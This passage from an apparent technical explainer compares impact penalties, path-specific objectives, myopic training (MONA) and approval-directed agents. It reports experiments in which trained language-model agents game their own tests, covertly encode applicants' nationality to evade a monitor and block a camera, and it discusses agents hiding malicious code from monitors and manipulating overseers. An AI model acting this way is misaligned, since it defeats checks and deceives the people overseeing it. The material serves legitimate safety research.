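Krakovna and colleagues also tried a version that counted only whether a state was reachable at all, and penalized only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version didn't penalize it, and the agent had nothing to offset. When they penalized gains too, offsetting returned.

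In both worlds, the bad behaviour appeared when the agent could reduce its penalty by moving the world towards the baseline. The penalty had made this a goal, and the agents pursued it by counteracting either changes made by others (interference) or improvements they had made themselves (offsetting).

A path-specific agent has no such goal. If the vase is the delicate state and the default is inaction, the agent plans as though the vase will break whatever it does, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt. But it also has no reason to rescue the vase if its reward depends on the vase being intact at the end.

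Designers sometimes want an agent to move the world back towards a baseline. If a barging agent has accidentally knocked the person in, the inaction baseline gives it a reason to pull them out, because the rescue stops further penalties. The stepwise baseline and the path-specific objective give it no such reason, and a stepwise penalty on changes in either direction would penalise the rescue itself.

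Designers might try to prevent interference by exempting anything that other people choose to do from the penalty. The person could then swim without interference. But if the short way were open, an agent could clear the path by persuading the person to swim, without being penalized.

### Choosing between them

Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is that an agent will manipulate something on purpose. With this objective, users of a recommender system can still discover new interests, which designers may welcome. A penalty suits cases where designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any source. In Carey's example, other people's posts put a recommender system's users at risk of political extremism. Designers might want the system to counter this by suppressing such posts, but a path-specific objective would give it no reason to.

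The system in this example is therefore meant to do what would count as interference in the sushi restaurant. The baseline still has to match that purpose. Users' opinions after seeing inert posts would work as a baseline, because they leave out the influence of extremist posts. A baseline of what users would see if the system did nothing might include that influence.

The methods also differ in what designers can learn from experiments. Both formulas need one person's responses to two different actions, which nobody can observe together. Carey suggests that a penalty can avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Designers could show the recommendations to one randomly chosen group and the inert posts to another, then compare the distributions of opinions.

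This makes the penalty measurable but also weaker. If a recommender system turned half its users from left to right and the other half from right to left, the penalty would be zero, because the distribution of opinions would stay the same even though every user's opinion had changed.

### How close the two methods come

One reason to treat penalties and path-specific objectives as one mechanism is that both use the forecast $Z_{\bar a}$. In their tutorial slides, Carey and colleagues draw both methods with a node for the preferences users would have after seeing safe content. The options for producing the forecast also correspond to penalty baselines. A fixed state recorded at the start is the starting-state baseline, and a forecast that designers renew at every decision is close to the stepwise baseline. A single simulator could serve both methods, and an error in it would affect both.

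A penalty also removes a path, the arrow from the present action to the baseline $Z_{\bar a}$. The baseline has to stay the same whichever action the agent considers, since otherwise the agent could lower the penalty by moving the baseline. But the penalty leaves the arrow from the action to the actual $Z$, and the incentive comes from that arrow.

The methods also converge as the weight $\lambda$ grows. In a world without randomness and with a limited number of actions, a large enough $\lambda$ rules out every action that moves $Z$ off its default course. For the remaining actions, $Z_a = Z_{\bar a}$, so the penalised agent maximises the same quantity as the path-specific agent, but has fewer actions to choose from. If the path-specific agent's best action does not change $Z$, the two agents do equally well on the path-specific objective, as in the original barging task. In the first variant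 they differ however large the weight becomes, because the penalty rules out the middle way.

This is the best argument that the methods share one mechanism, but it concerns behaviour, and the agents' incentives differ more as the penalty's weight $\lambda$ grows. Suppose the agent might startle the person into the water as it passed. If that happened, the penalised agent would lose $\lambda$ and the path-specific agent would lose nothing. If $\lambda$ were very large and the penalty applied only to the person's position, the penalised agent would have an incentive to tie the person to a railing before passing.

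Demski's *Partial Agency* offers a broader reason to group the methods together. It describes researchers who try to avert instrumental incentives, or to stop an agent from manipulating human values, as trying to "add barriers to full agency". The post doesn't mention impact measures, but they seem to fit this description because a penalised agent gives up some of the reward it could have had.

Demski's account of how such limits arise fits penalties less well. He suggests that partial agency comes from learning processes that give no credit for influence through some channel. He contrasts this with adding carefully balanced incentives to a full optimiser until it is indifferent to the channel. A penalty is an added incentive, but it isn't designed to produce indifference. The penalised agent uses every channel it has, including the one through $Z$, to maximise its reward minus the penalty.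 That makes it a full agent with a different goal, though Demski calls the division between partial and full agency "very crude".

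## Myopic training

Myopic training closely fits Demski's description of partial agency, in which a learning process gives no credit for influence through some channel, in this case the future.

### How later reward reaches earlier actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning passes reward back from later steps to the actions that made it possible. One standard method, value iteration, does this explicitly. It gives each state a value, the total reward an agent can still expect from there, and works backwards from the last step:

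$$\text{value}_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{value}_{t+1}(s')\big] \Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and all values start at 0. In the barging task, the first update counts only immediate reward. The best action is the long way, worth 1, when the person is on the path, and the short way, worth 10, when the person is in the river. The second update adds the value of the next state to each action's reward. Pushing is now worth 0 + 10, so the agent pushes.

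Developers train language-model agents on the same principle. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that is rewarded for the number of tests its work passes, with that final reward applied to the whole interaction without discounting. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, says that a central problem in the field is how to divide credit for one late reward among many steps.

A one-step horizon stops this process after the first update:

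$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{one-step: } r(s_i,a_i)$$

The barging agent now scores pushing at 0 and takes the long way for 1.

Designers could also make an agent short-sighted by lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ without setting it to 0. Pushing would then be worth $10\gamma$, so $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.1 to prevent it. If the ice cream were worth 1,000, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.001. Like the weight of a penalty, the discount factor has to be chosen to suit the size of the reward, whereas a one-step horizon works for any reward that arrives after the first step.

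A purely one-step agent is often useless, because the first steps of most tasks earn nothing. MONA, the main attempt to make myopic training practical, adds the overseer's approval $r^A$ to the immediate reward $r^I$:

$$\text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues also describe a range of objectives between this one and ordinary training. If one counts steps so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, the $M$-step objective is

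$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

With $M$ above 1, rewards beyond the horizon still have some influence. An agent with $M = 2$ counts the rewards of this step and the next, but it learned how to act at the next step by also counting the reward of the step after that. A reward two steps away can therefore change what the agent will do at the next step, and so which action looks best now. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than that of ordinary optimisation.

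### Which incentives the horizon removes

A theorem in the MONA paper compares the control incentives of ordinary and MONA agents. Let $s_i$ be the state that the action $a_i$ immediately produces. When choosing $a_i$, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over $s_i$, every later state, and every reward from $r_i$ onwards, while a MONA agent has a control incentive only over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

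The proof reads the paths off the diagram. In ordinary training, a path leads from the action to each later reward:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

The causal diagram for MONA has the same arrows, but $r_j$ no longer counts as a utility for this decision, so no path through a later state ends in a utility. Whether the agent gains by influencing $s_i$ or its overseer's approval still depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

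This is the same operation as the path-specific objective, with everything after the present step as the protected variable. Suppose designers score an action $a$ using its own immediate reward but the later rewards that would have followed from a default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(a) + \sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j(\bar a)\right]$$

The sum is the same for every candidate action, so it cannot affect the choice, and dropping it leaves the one-step objective. Using this objective doesn't require choosing a default or estimating what would have followed from it. It also avoids the recanting-witness problem, because the agent can try an action and observe the immediate reward.

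Designers also don't have to say which later variables are delicate. But the horizon removes every path through later states and rewards, including harmless ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a recommender simulation. They treated users' tastes as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they thought it fine for a system to win loyalty by giving good service. The path-specific system could still earn credit for building loyalty, whereas a one-step system would get no credit for building loyalty or for changing tastes.

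| Path from action to reward | Path-specific objective | One-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Through a delicate variable, reward now | removed | kept |
| Through a delicate variable, reward later | removed | removed |
| Through other variables, reward now | kept | kept |
| Through other variables, reward later | kept | removed |

### When pushing and running are one action

In the original barging task, both agents take the long way for different reasons. The path-specific agent calculates that a push would not clear the path, while the one-step agent ignores the ice cream because it comes a step too late.

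A variant constructed for this comparison distinguishes them. In this variant, the agent can reach the ice cream within a single step if it takes the short way, knocking the person into the river as it goes.

| Action | Ordinary score | One-step score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge down the short way | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The myopic agent charges and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path at the end of the step. Charging fails in that calculation, so the agent takes the long way.

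MONA's overseer could still prevent the charge by disapproving of it. The charge would score 10 plus the approval, so the approval would have to be below −9. The penalty for pushing had to be just as large in the original task. Setting such a penalty requires someone to recognise the harm and quantify it, and the path-specific objective was meant for cases in which nobody can do that.

The opposite case is a harmless plan that takes two steps. Suppose a third route would earn 5 without disturbing anyone, but a locked gate blocks it. Fetching the key takes one step and earns nothing. The path-specific agent fetches the key, because neither the key nor the gate is delicate. The one-step agent takes the long way, which earns 1. MONA's agent fetches the key only if the overseer's approval makes that worth more than 1.

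The protection myopic training offers depends partly on where designers set the boundaries between steps. In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural choice, but designers can choose something larger. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough, with a margin of safety, that the agent could not do unacceptable harm within it.

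### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

The original barging task is multi-step reward hacking, because the agent must both push and run to earn the reward of 10. Charging down the short way is *single-step reward hacking*, in which one unwanted action is enough to earn high reward.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing only the incentive for multi-step hacks is still progress, because single actions are easier to judge. An agent that acts over many steps has more strategies available, and it can use early steps to undermine the evaluation of later ones. It can also gradually move into situations that no human has seen, where people have little to rely on except the reward.

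This practical argument has exceptions. An overseer may find a long series of small edits easier to follow than one enormous edit, and larger steps turn multi-step hacks into single-step ones. MONA therefore helps only if people can judge a step of the chosen size.

### Writing tests before code

The first of the three main experiments models a developer who relies on an AI to help check the AI's own work. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a programming problem in ordinary language. It writes ten tests in the first step and code in the second, and its reward for the code depends on the share of those tests the code passes. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem.

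Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the earlier step in which the agent wrote the tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was gaming the tests. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, so the agent lost no credit for correctness, and they made the program trivial to write. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent had the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither had written.

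In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of the researchers, Filan objected that even under MONA, an agent that always gets full marks for easy tests has no obvious reason to write hard ones. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried a score for correctness alone. Myopia thus removes a reason to write bad tests, but the incentive to write good ones must come from elsewhere, in this case probably from the higher scores for thorough tests.

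MONA also left open a hack that needed only one step. In the second step, the agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Some agents did this, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and the researchers discouraged it with a penalty on long programs.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. This left room for training to improve its performance, so the experiment could show a difference.

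### Loan decisions

The second experiment tests whether an agent will hide its reasons from a monitor. The agent reads an invented loan application and writes a summary without the applicant's nationality. It then decides whether to accept the application, seeing only its own summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality would be tempting. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of those labels at random, and then gave every accepted applicant one nationality and every rejected applicant another. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality is

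$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Over five random seeds, MONA agents reached roughly that score. Ordinary agents scored higher, which required using nationality, yet the monitor barely penalised them because their summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality in a way it did not detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, leaving the correct answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

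A path-specific objective would have been hard to apply here because designers would have had to identify the part of the summary that carried the hidden information, and the monitor had already failed to find it. With the one-step horizon, they didn't need to know how the information travelled, because the summary got no credit for anything that happened at the decision.

The monitor mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the ordinary agents still conveyed nationality covertly. The researchers suspect that Gemini's earlier training made it reluctant to mention nationality openly, so it found the covert method first.

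The MONA paper also tests whether the hack really needed two steps, by having an untrained copy of Gemini make decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well as the agent, so most of the hack's success came from the summary. Later, the agent's own decisions mattered more, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate the two steps. MONA gives no credit for either version of the hack, because in both the reward arrives after the summary.

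### The blocked camera

Both language-model tasks have only two steps. For longer tasks, the researchers used a 4×4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in for a reward of nearly 2.

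Approval came from a simulated overseer based on a policy that pushes in only one box. The researchers varied the horizon $M$ from 1 to the full 50 steps. MONA agents never learned to block the camera, but as the horizon grew, agents blocked it from more and more starting positions, beginning with those where blocking took the fewest steps.

When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task. In the interview with Filan, Lindner said that a horizon of about 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval. Larger errors narrowed the range of horizons long enough for the task but short enough to keep agents from learning to block the camera. If blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could have a longer horizon without learning to do it. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

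The researchers also trained neural networks on this task with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the rates from the results they released:

| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and gets extra reward | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

An agent might avoid the trick only because it never found it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that the horizon changes what training rewards, as well as what the agent happens to try.

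A further experiment with language models was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents often tried to coordinate while they were learning, but they settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether MONA would prevent this kind of collusion.

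### What a short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose early steps look pointless to its overseer, however well it would have worked. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Since few people would have approved of it in advance, an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

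Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated how much MONA would limit performance. Commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it, and a very strong player might have rated it well. Lindner agreed that MONA might produce play well beyond human level, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. To settle the question, Filan proposed training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

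A theorem in the MONA paper covers the special case where the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn after it. In that case, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, measured by the specified reward. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it can improve on the expert, which it couldn't do by copying.

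Lengthening the horizon doesn't always recover the lost reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes one choice and then receives three rewards in turn. Lindner recalled rewards like these, which match the totals in the paper:

| | First reward | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a one-step horizon, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. With a two-step horizon, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which is far worse over all three steps. With a three-step horizon, it takes the upper path again.

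The same possibility prevents a proof that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. The first step of a hack might happen to earn high immediate reward or approval for an unrelated reason. The agent would then take that step without any incentive to set up the hack, and could exploit the result afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less likely than hacks that training searches for. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a trained model might still plan ahead for other reasons.

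### What has happened since

In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. One is optimisation, which passes actual later rewards back to earlier actions. The other is the reward itself, when the person setting it considers an action's likely consequences. MONA relies only on the second. In the comments, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, stressed that scoring each step separately differs from not passing rewards back. An agent can receive a score at every step and still learn to sacrifice one score for later ones. The ordinary agents in the loan experiment were scored on the summary but learned to hide nationality anyway.

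By this standard, some familiar training methods are already myopic. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to MONA, because people rate a single response and training improves that response. The difference matters more for agents, which act many times before anyone judges the result. He suggested that developers might let an agent do research for an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the outcome.

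The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Shah wrote that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, and even less that took several steps. The cheating rates that Vaid and Faisal report for 2026 models suggest that the first of these claims is out of date, although neither source separates single-step from multi-step cheating.

The evidence that MONA works for language models still rests mainly on the two original tasks, each of which has two steps and was designed to make hacking easy. Lindner said the team had originally wanted far more realistic coding tasks, but multi-step training of language models was too unreliable when they began. He expected it to be much easier by mid-2025. Shah said that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped that others would continue. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from 2026, tries other sources of approval,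 but only in the small grid world.

Training for long tasks often relies on the process that MONA removes. *T1*, for example, passes the final reward back over the whole interaction. Its main defence against reward hacking is to reject, before training begins, tasks that an agent could game. This keeps the benefits of a long horizon, but it works only for hacks that developers can recognise in advance.

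## Approval-directed agents

MONA relies on an overseer's judgements for foresight rather than on training. In 2014, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, proposed an agent guided entirely by such judgements.

### Christiano's proposal

Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later article in which Christiano compares this design with goal-directed ones, calls the rating $V(a)$, the extent to which the human operator would consider $a$ a good action "upon reflection". With $U$ as the utility of an outcome, the two kinds of agent maximise

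$$\text{goal-directed: } \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome of } a)] \qquad\qquad \text{approval-directed: } \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

Goal-directed and approval-directed agents can act differently even if the agent, Arthur, wants the same thing as his overseer, Hugh. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the move most likely to win, whereas an approval-directed Arthur plays the move Hugh would judge best. If a brilliant move makes no sense to Hugh even after long thought, the approval-directed Arthur won't play it, so his play is limited by the weaker of the two players.

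Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it. If Hugh rates actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur does mediocre work, which Hugh can notice and then rate more carefully. Hugh also doesn't have to decide in advance what he would want in every situation.

The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for going round, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and Arthur goes round.

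### The path through the overseer

In a causal diagram, approval replaces the path through the world with a path through the overseer's judgement:

$$\text{ordinary: } \text{action} \rightarrow \text{world} \rightarrow \text{reward} \qquad\qquad \text{approval: } \text{action} \rightarrow \text{judgement} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

An approval-directed agent's action still changes the world, but its actual consequences no longer affect its reward. The overseer judges the action partly by forecasting those consequences from what the overseer already knows.

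Using an overseer's approval as the objective removes the same paths as a one-step horizon, but it adds a path from the agent's action through the overseer's judgement. A path-specific objective uses a value that does not depend on the action being considered, whereas an overseer's forecast has to depend on it, because approval that was the same for every action would give no guidance. The agent can therefore have a control incentive over the judgement, according to the graphical test. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

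In the variant of the barging task where the agent can charge down the short way in one step, MONA's overseer has to give the charge an approval below −9, because the agent also gets a reward of 10 for the ice cream. Christiano's agent gets no reward for the ice cream, so its overseer only has to rate the long way above the charge, however much the ice cream is worth. But an overseer who doesn't realise that someone is standing on the path may approve the charge.

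An agent could exploit this by describing its action misleadingly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that agents could explain their actions before the overseer rates them, but warn that these explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely. With a one-step horizon, the agent still has no incentive to make the overseer more trusting in later steps.

It also matters whether the agent searches over single actions or whole sequences of them. In a discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader imagined a simulated copy of Hugh rating a detailed description of everything Arthur might do, and predicted that the search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashed him into approving. Someone replied that this requires a search over whole sequences. If Hugh rates one action at a time, the search can find only single actions that win his approval, though some of these may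 still exploit his mistakes.

Arbital's *In defense of maximization* proposes that the overseer get help from other AI systems. These could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections to an action, or argue for alternatives while the overseer moderates. Slightly weaker systems could look for faults in the approval process beforehand, which matters most if a fault could cause immediate, irreversible damage. This help makes the overseer harder to fool if the helpers are honest. But a better-informed overseer may also forecast the agent's measured success more accurately, which can restore some of the incentives that approval was meant to remove.

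### From forecasts to real outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe, and approval depends more on outcomes in the methods lower in the table.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | steps the overseer would know how to use |
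| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | steps whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | also hacks that only the predictor foresees |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | also hacks the overseer might complete unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | any hack that works in the simulator |
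| Lets the agent finish for real and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | any hack that ordinary training would reward |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It allows more than the first because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out.

The MONA paper illustrates how the second method can prevent a hack nobody has thought of. It imagines an agent that earns money through a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending malicious emails. A monitor scans outgoing code. With ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the monitor misses it, because this earns more money later. An overseer who predicts how useful each step will be has no reason to rate compressing the code above leaving it alone. The agent therefore gains nothing by compressing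 it, even if the overseer has never considered this trick.

A prediction market could restore the incentive. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary secretly conveys the applicant's nationality and correctly predict that the agent will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why its predicted reward was high. This error occurs because the market accurately predicts the measured reward, which isn't quite what the designers want.

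Filan observed that an overseer is safe if they fail to foresee the high reward, or if they foresee it and understand the bad method behind it. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the high reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this unlikely in a person, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested another case, where an agent sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer may correctly expect the company or program to meet the target without being able to predict how.

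In the last row of the table, the approval for an action equals the expected discounted reward from all later steps, so MONA's objective is the same sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. In the barging task, pushing the person would then earn an immediate reward of 0 and, without discounting, an approval of 10, so even a one-step agent would push.

A sufficiently accurate prediction of an outcome has the same effect as observing it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn, the MONA agent is itself optimal for the specified reward. They present this as evidence that approval can make a short-sighted agent fully capable, but it also means that the agent will learn a hack if the specified reward favours one. Their camera experiment avoided this because the approval came from a policy trained on the reward the designers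 wanted, which was −1 for each box after the first. If the approval had come from an optimal policy for the flawed reward, the theorem implies that the agent would have learned to block the camera.

### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested an outcome-based form of approval in the loan task. The agent wrote its summary, and a frozen model read it and accepted or rejected the application. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Because the frozen model received no further training, the agent could not coordinate with its later self. Like decoupled approval, the method uses feedback that does not come from the agent's next action.

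But the agent could still learn how the frozen model responded to different summaries, and the hacking returned. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decision. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the decision.

The ordinary agents in the main experiment also used tone. Two of their summaries covered applications that were identical except that one applicant was Welsh and the other English. Both applicants earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's warned that it left "very little disposable income". In the invented data, the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. A model can respond to this difference in tone without learning it as a code, because a more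 negative summary already makes rejection more likely.

The agent's horizon was still a single step, but its approval contained the path that the horizon was supposed to remove:

$$\text{summary} \rightarrow \text{frozen model's decision} \rightarrow \text{approval}$$

The theorem that MONA does at least as well as an expert assumes this kind of approval, and here the frozen model replaces the expert. The theorem covers only measured reward, so it doesn't rule out improvements that come from hacking.

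### Learned approval

In the original camera experiment, approval came from a simulated overseer with exact knowledge of the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by Nathan Heath, replaces this overseer with two simple statistical models trained on recorded behaviour. One predicts the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

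In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked but usually failed the task. It showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This run trained the two models on 512 examples and the agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million training steps. No run with learned approval lasted more than 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. All the runs used the same toy environment or a harder version of it.

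An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little chance to exploit the camera, so these results don't show that learned approval prevents hacking. Heath points out that longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back. Comparing this agent with one given ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps would help, because the ordinarily trained agent might not have learned to hack by then either.

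The second model also had examples of hacking to learn from. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can identify, so even a successful long run with this kind of approval would not test MONA's main use.

### Ngo's argument against myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on immediate approval makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. Suppose an agent sends an email. With ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and training will credit the earlier decision to send the email. A supervisor giving immediate approval has to predict whether the email will work. For a program like AlphaGo, the supervisor would have to judge every move instead of just checking who won.

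The supervisor could wait until the end and then rate each earlier action separately, but this makes manipulation easier. If a series of actions misleads the supervisor about how good the final state is, the supervisor may approve every action that contributed to the deception.

Ngo thought that even predictions could lead to manipulation. He described an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may influence the supervisor, who then rates the first paragraph more highly. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but Ngo doubted that it could train an agent for a task such as designing a rocket, where the right choice of bolts depends on details months ahead.

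When Filan raised this argument, Lindner agreed that a policy of long-term manipulation could be optimal even under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small change towards manipulation would have to earn more approval than the alternatives. Filan suggested a case in which it might. An agent making chemicals happens to make a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer foresees that the chemical would make them approve of the result, so they approve of making it now. Training would then favour stronger versions. Lindner replied that in this case the future reward had leaked into the approval. He also expected an overseer to be more suspicious when predicting the chemical's effects than after taking it.

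Ngo's most general objection is that the short horizon itself does no work. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$. One can construct a reward for ordinary training that leads to the same optimal behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the agent could gain from the next state. In the barging task, for example, suppose the overseer gives 1 for taking the long way, −1 for pushing the person, and 3 for taking the short way once the person is in the river. Nothing follows the last step, and $\gamma$ is 1.

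| Training | Long way | Push, then short way |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, on approval | 1 | −1 for the push |
| Ordinary, on Ngo's converted reward | 1 | (−1 − 3) + 3 = −1 |
| Ordinary, on the same approval | 1 | −1 + 3 = 2 |

Ordinary training with the converted reward leads to the same choice as myopic training. But if designers just add up the overseer's approvals, the agent pushes the person, because the later approval of 3 outweighs the −1. So the horizon matters unless designers do the conversion. Shah asked why anyone would, since approval already shows which actions deserve credit. He also argued that small errors in approval are less likely to reward a catastrophe than small errors in a reward that the agent pursues over many steps.

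The MONA experiments test the horizon by using identical supervision for both kinds of training, as in the first and third rows of the table. The frozen-model experiment changes the source of approval while keeping the horizon at one step. In the loan task, the results were:

| Feedback on the summary | Horizon | Effect of nationality on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's rating | whole task | large |
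| Monitor's rating | one step | little or none |
| Reward for the frozen model's decision | one step | clear |

The first two rows show that the horizon matters for a given source of feedback, and the last two show that a short horizon isn't enough if approval depends on outcomes. A further test in the camera task separated the effects of approval and horizon. Agents without any approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. This suggests that approval mainly makes a short-horizon agent competent, and that poor approval can be less safe than no approval.

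These experiments don't settle Ngo's objection about the difficulty of supervision. The monitor in the loan task only penalised references to nationality, so it gave the agent almost no guidance on how to write a useful summary. When Filan asked why the MONA agent's summaries were useful anyway, Lindner suggested that the model probably already tended to write them that way, and that the applications were short enough to summarise easily. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that an overseer's approval can teach a language model a long task it can't already do.

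## Stop-gradients and self-fulfilling predictions

A published forecast can change what it describes. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, readers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system that learns to publish forecasts could therefore reduce its error by understanding the world better or by making it easier to predict. A stop-gradient keeps training from rewarding the second method.

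In JAX, a machine learning library, a stop-gradient is a single instruction. The derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is normally 6, but with a stop-gradient on $x$ it is 0. If we write $x^2$ as $x \times x$ and apply the stop-gradient to only one factor, the derivative is 3, because the calculation treats that factor as a constant and counts only the effect of $x$ through the other.

### A payoff that depends on a strategy twice

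Demski's *Partial Agency* is about payoffs of this kind. In a game, a player's strategy $x$ affects the payoff directly, through the player's own moves. It also affects it indirectly if other players know the strategy and adapt to it. With $y(x)$ as their reaction, the payoff is $U(x, y(x))$, and a small change in strategy has two effects:

$$\frac{dU}{dx} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dx}$$

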